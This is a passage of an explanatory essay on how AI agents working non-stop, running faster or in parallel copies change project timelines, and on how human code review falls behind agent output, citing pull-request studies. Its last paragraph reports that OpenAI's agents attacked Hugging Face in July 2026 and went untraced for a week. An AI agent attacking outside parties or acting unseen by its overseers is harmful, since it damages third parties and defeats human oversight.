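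### Faster thinking and more copies

Thinking faster than a person can save an agent much more time than working longer. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, describes a hypothetical person who thinks 60 times as fast as other people. Keeping ordinary office hours, that person could finish the 2,000-hour project in 33 hours, or just over four working days. A worker who gives up all rest can work at most 4.2 times as many hours as in a forty-hour week, because a week has only 168 hours.

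The gains from speed and continuous operation multiply, so an agent that thinks ten times as fast as a person and never stops could finish a project in 1/42 of the time. But both gains apply only to the part of the schedule that the agent controls. The table uses the formula above to show how much sooner a project would finish.

| Share of the schedule that can't be shortened | Working non-stop | Thinking ten times as fast in office hours | Both |
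|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 times | 10 times | 42 times |
| 10 percent | 3.2 times | 5.3 times | 8.2 times |
| 30 percent | 2.1 times | 2.7 times | 3.2 times |
| 50 percent | 1.6 times | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |

For a very fast agent, working through the night makes a large difference only if almost nothing else holds up the project. Training a new AI model, for example, can take months, and the chips already run day and night. Researchers who never sleep can't shorten the training by working longer, though they might find a way to train the model with less computing.

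Unlike non-stop operation, running a model faster also reduces the total work that a given amount of computing power can do. Aschenbrenner cites an estimate by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt that the computing power for *k*³ copies of a model could instead run one copy *k*² times as fast. To match the 4.2-fold gain from working non-stop, *k* would have to be about 2. One fast copy would then replace about eight and a half ordinary ones but do only as much work as 4.2 of them, halving total output. The estimate is theoretical, and the actual loss depends on the model and the chips. But an operator that wants one urgent job done sooner should probably let the agent work through the night before paying for extra speed.

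More copies increase total output, but less than proportionally. In the model Forethought describes, research progress depends on the number of researchers raised to a power of at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts and have to coordinate. For example, 4.2 researchers working ordinary hours would make only about twice as much progress as one if the power were 0.5. A single researcher working 4.2 times as long wouldn't need to coordinate with anyone, and could make closer to 4.2 times as much progress. This is the best argument that long hours are worth more than the same number of hours from extra copies. It assumes the researcher keeps track of everything over those hours, which agents can do only as well as their notes allow.

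The number of copies can also keep growing, whereas the gain from working without rest happens only once. According to 80,000 Hours, the number of AI models that can run on a given set of chips has more than tripled every year for the past five years. At that rate, the number grows by another factor of 4.2 in less than 16 months.

Present use of agents also depends heavily on running copies in parallel. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the heaviest 1 percent of its internal users regularly run more than 60 hours of agent work a day, which takes at least three agents at once. Across its research organisation, OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026, taking a workday as eight hours. One agent per researcher running day and night would give almost the same figure, but many researchers run several at a time, so a typical agent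 probably works for much less than 24 hours a day. Jungco's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) points out that the figure measures running time and doesn't mean that agents do the work of three more researchers.

### When does unbroken work matter?

The benefit of working non-stop on short jobs depends heavily on when they arrive. If an eight-hour job arrives at nine on Monday morning, a person and an equally fast agent will both finish it by five that afternoon, ignoring lunch. If it arrives at five on Friday afternoon, the agent will finish at one on Saturday morning and the person at five on Monday afternoon. The agent takes eight hours and the person takes 72, a ninefold gain. The average gain of 4.2 times applies only to jobs that last many weeks.

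For many long jobs, a company could get the same result by using more people or more agents for fewer hours each. The billing project has hundreds of files, and several instances could each translate some of them. A mathematical proof may be harder to divide, because nobody can start the tenth step until they know how the ninth turned out. Extra copies can explore alternatives or check earlier steps, but the main line of reasoning advances only as fast as one worker can follow it. Continuous operation is most valuable for this kind of work, provided the steps don't require long waits for people or experiments.

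Continuous operation also matters when finishing first is worth more than saving money. Suppose a company learns on a Monday morning that its software has a security flaw, and repairing it takes 60 hours of work that can't be divided. An agent would finish on Wednesday evening, while one person working ordinary hours would finish on Wednesday of the following week, giving an attacker an extra week to use the flaw. If the attacker also has an agent that works all night, a defender who stops for the weekend falls further behind. If both sides use agents, working non-stop gives neither an advantage, but a side that stops loses ground to the other.

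Monitoring is different because its value comes from having no gaps. A guard who works 40 hours a week leaves a building unwatched for 76 percent of the time, and a burglar can choose when to come. Employers already cover those hours with shifts, so the advantage of an AI monitor is that it could replace five salaries and might avoid the drop in attention that Mackworth's volunteers showed in the second half hour. It would still have to be accurate, because a system that watches at every hour but misses half the break-ins may be worse than a good guard who is there on the nights when break-ins happen.

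On problems that need a long train of thought, continuous operation gives an agent an advantage mainly when the problem fits into one context window and would take a person several days. The person loses time each morning remembering where they were. On longer problems, current agents have to hand work over from one context window to the next, and each handover may lose more than a night's sleep does.

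### Can people check all the work?

If people have to approve everything agents produce, the time they have for checking limits how much of it a company can use. Suppose every ten hours of an agent's work takes a person an hour to check. One reviewer with a forty-hour week can keep up with ten agents that work office hours. An agent that never stops needs 16.8 hours of checking a week, so the same reviewer can keep up with only two. With three, the backlog grows by more than ten hours of checking every week, and running the agents longer doesn't increase the amount of approved work.

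*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a company where something like this happened. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling, within a year, the number of pull requests merged per engineer. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which a colleague normally checks before someone merges it into the main version. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

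The company reached roughly twice its earlier rate in the tenth month. Developers' output rose by about 12 percent when they first used AI tools and kept growing as they used them more. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase. The study did not measure how many hours the agents ran, so it can't show how much of the gain came from nights and weekends. It does show what happened to review when the supply of code grew quickly, whatever the cause.

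The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by people fell from 89 percent to 68 percent. If these figures cover the same periods, the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Reviewers also increasingly approved changes without comment. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more pull requests than human review did.

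This caused no obvious harm. Developers did not have to undo or repair merged changes any more often than before. That could mean much of the earlier reviewing was unnecessary, or that automated review was good enough to replace it. But those measures include only problems someone has noticed, and problems in a large program can stay hidden for years. AI-written pull requests also took about 20 percent longer than others to get from first review to merging, so review still caused delays even though there was less of it.

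The company paid for AI tools without limiting their use, which makes it an unusually favourable case. Developers also chose when to start using the tools. He and colleagues therefore treat the results as strong evidence that the tools increased output, but not as an exact measure of how much.

Other companies may have similar problems with review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. In a typical quarter, the share of pull requests formally reviewed by another person was 8.1 percentage points lower among those with traces of AI use than among the rest. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few very productive contributors accounted for most of it. These contributors may also be the most likely to leave agents running.

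Using AI to review the work would reduce *f*, the share of the schedule that depends on people. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 percent of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, but only 13 to 23 percent let it write review comments on its own. Those who used AI for review were slightly more likely to report difficulties. Interviews suggested that the volume of pull requests had led them to use AI, rather than AI causing the difficulties.

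An AI reviewer can work all night alongside the agent whose work it checks, but a mistake it misses on Friday evening could affect all the work that builds on it before Monday. The gain in speed depends on how often people find such mistakes and how much work they have to throw away. If an agent completes 64 hours of work over a weekend and someone finds on Monday that it misunderstood the task in the first hour, the weekend's work has added almost nothing.

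Agents can also do harm before anyone notices, since 128 of the 168 hours in a week fall outside office hours. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July 2026, but OpenAI did not trace the attack to them until 20 July.
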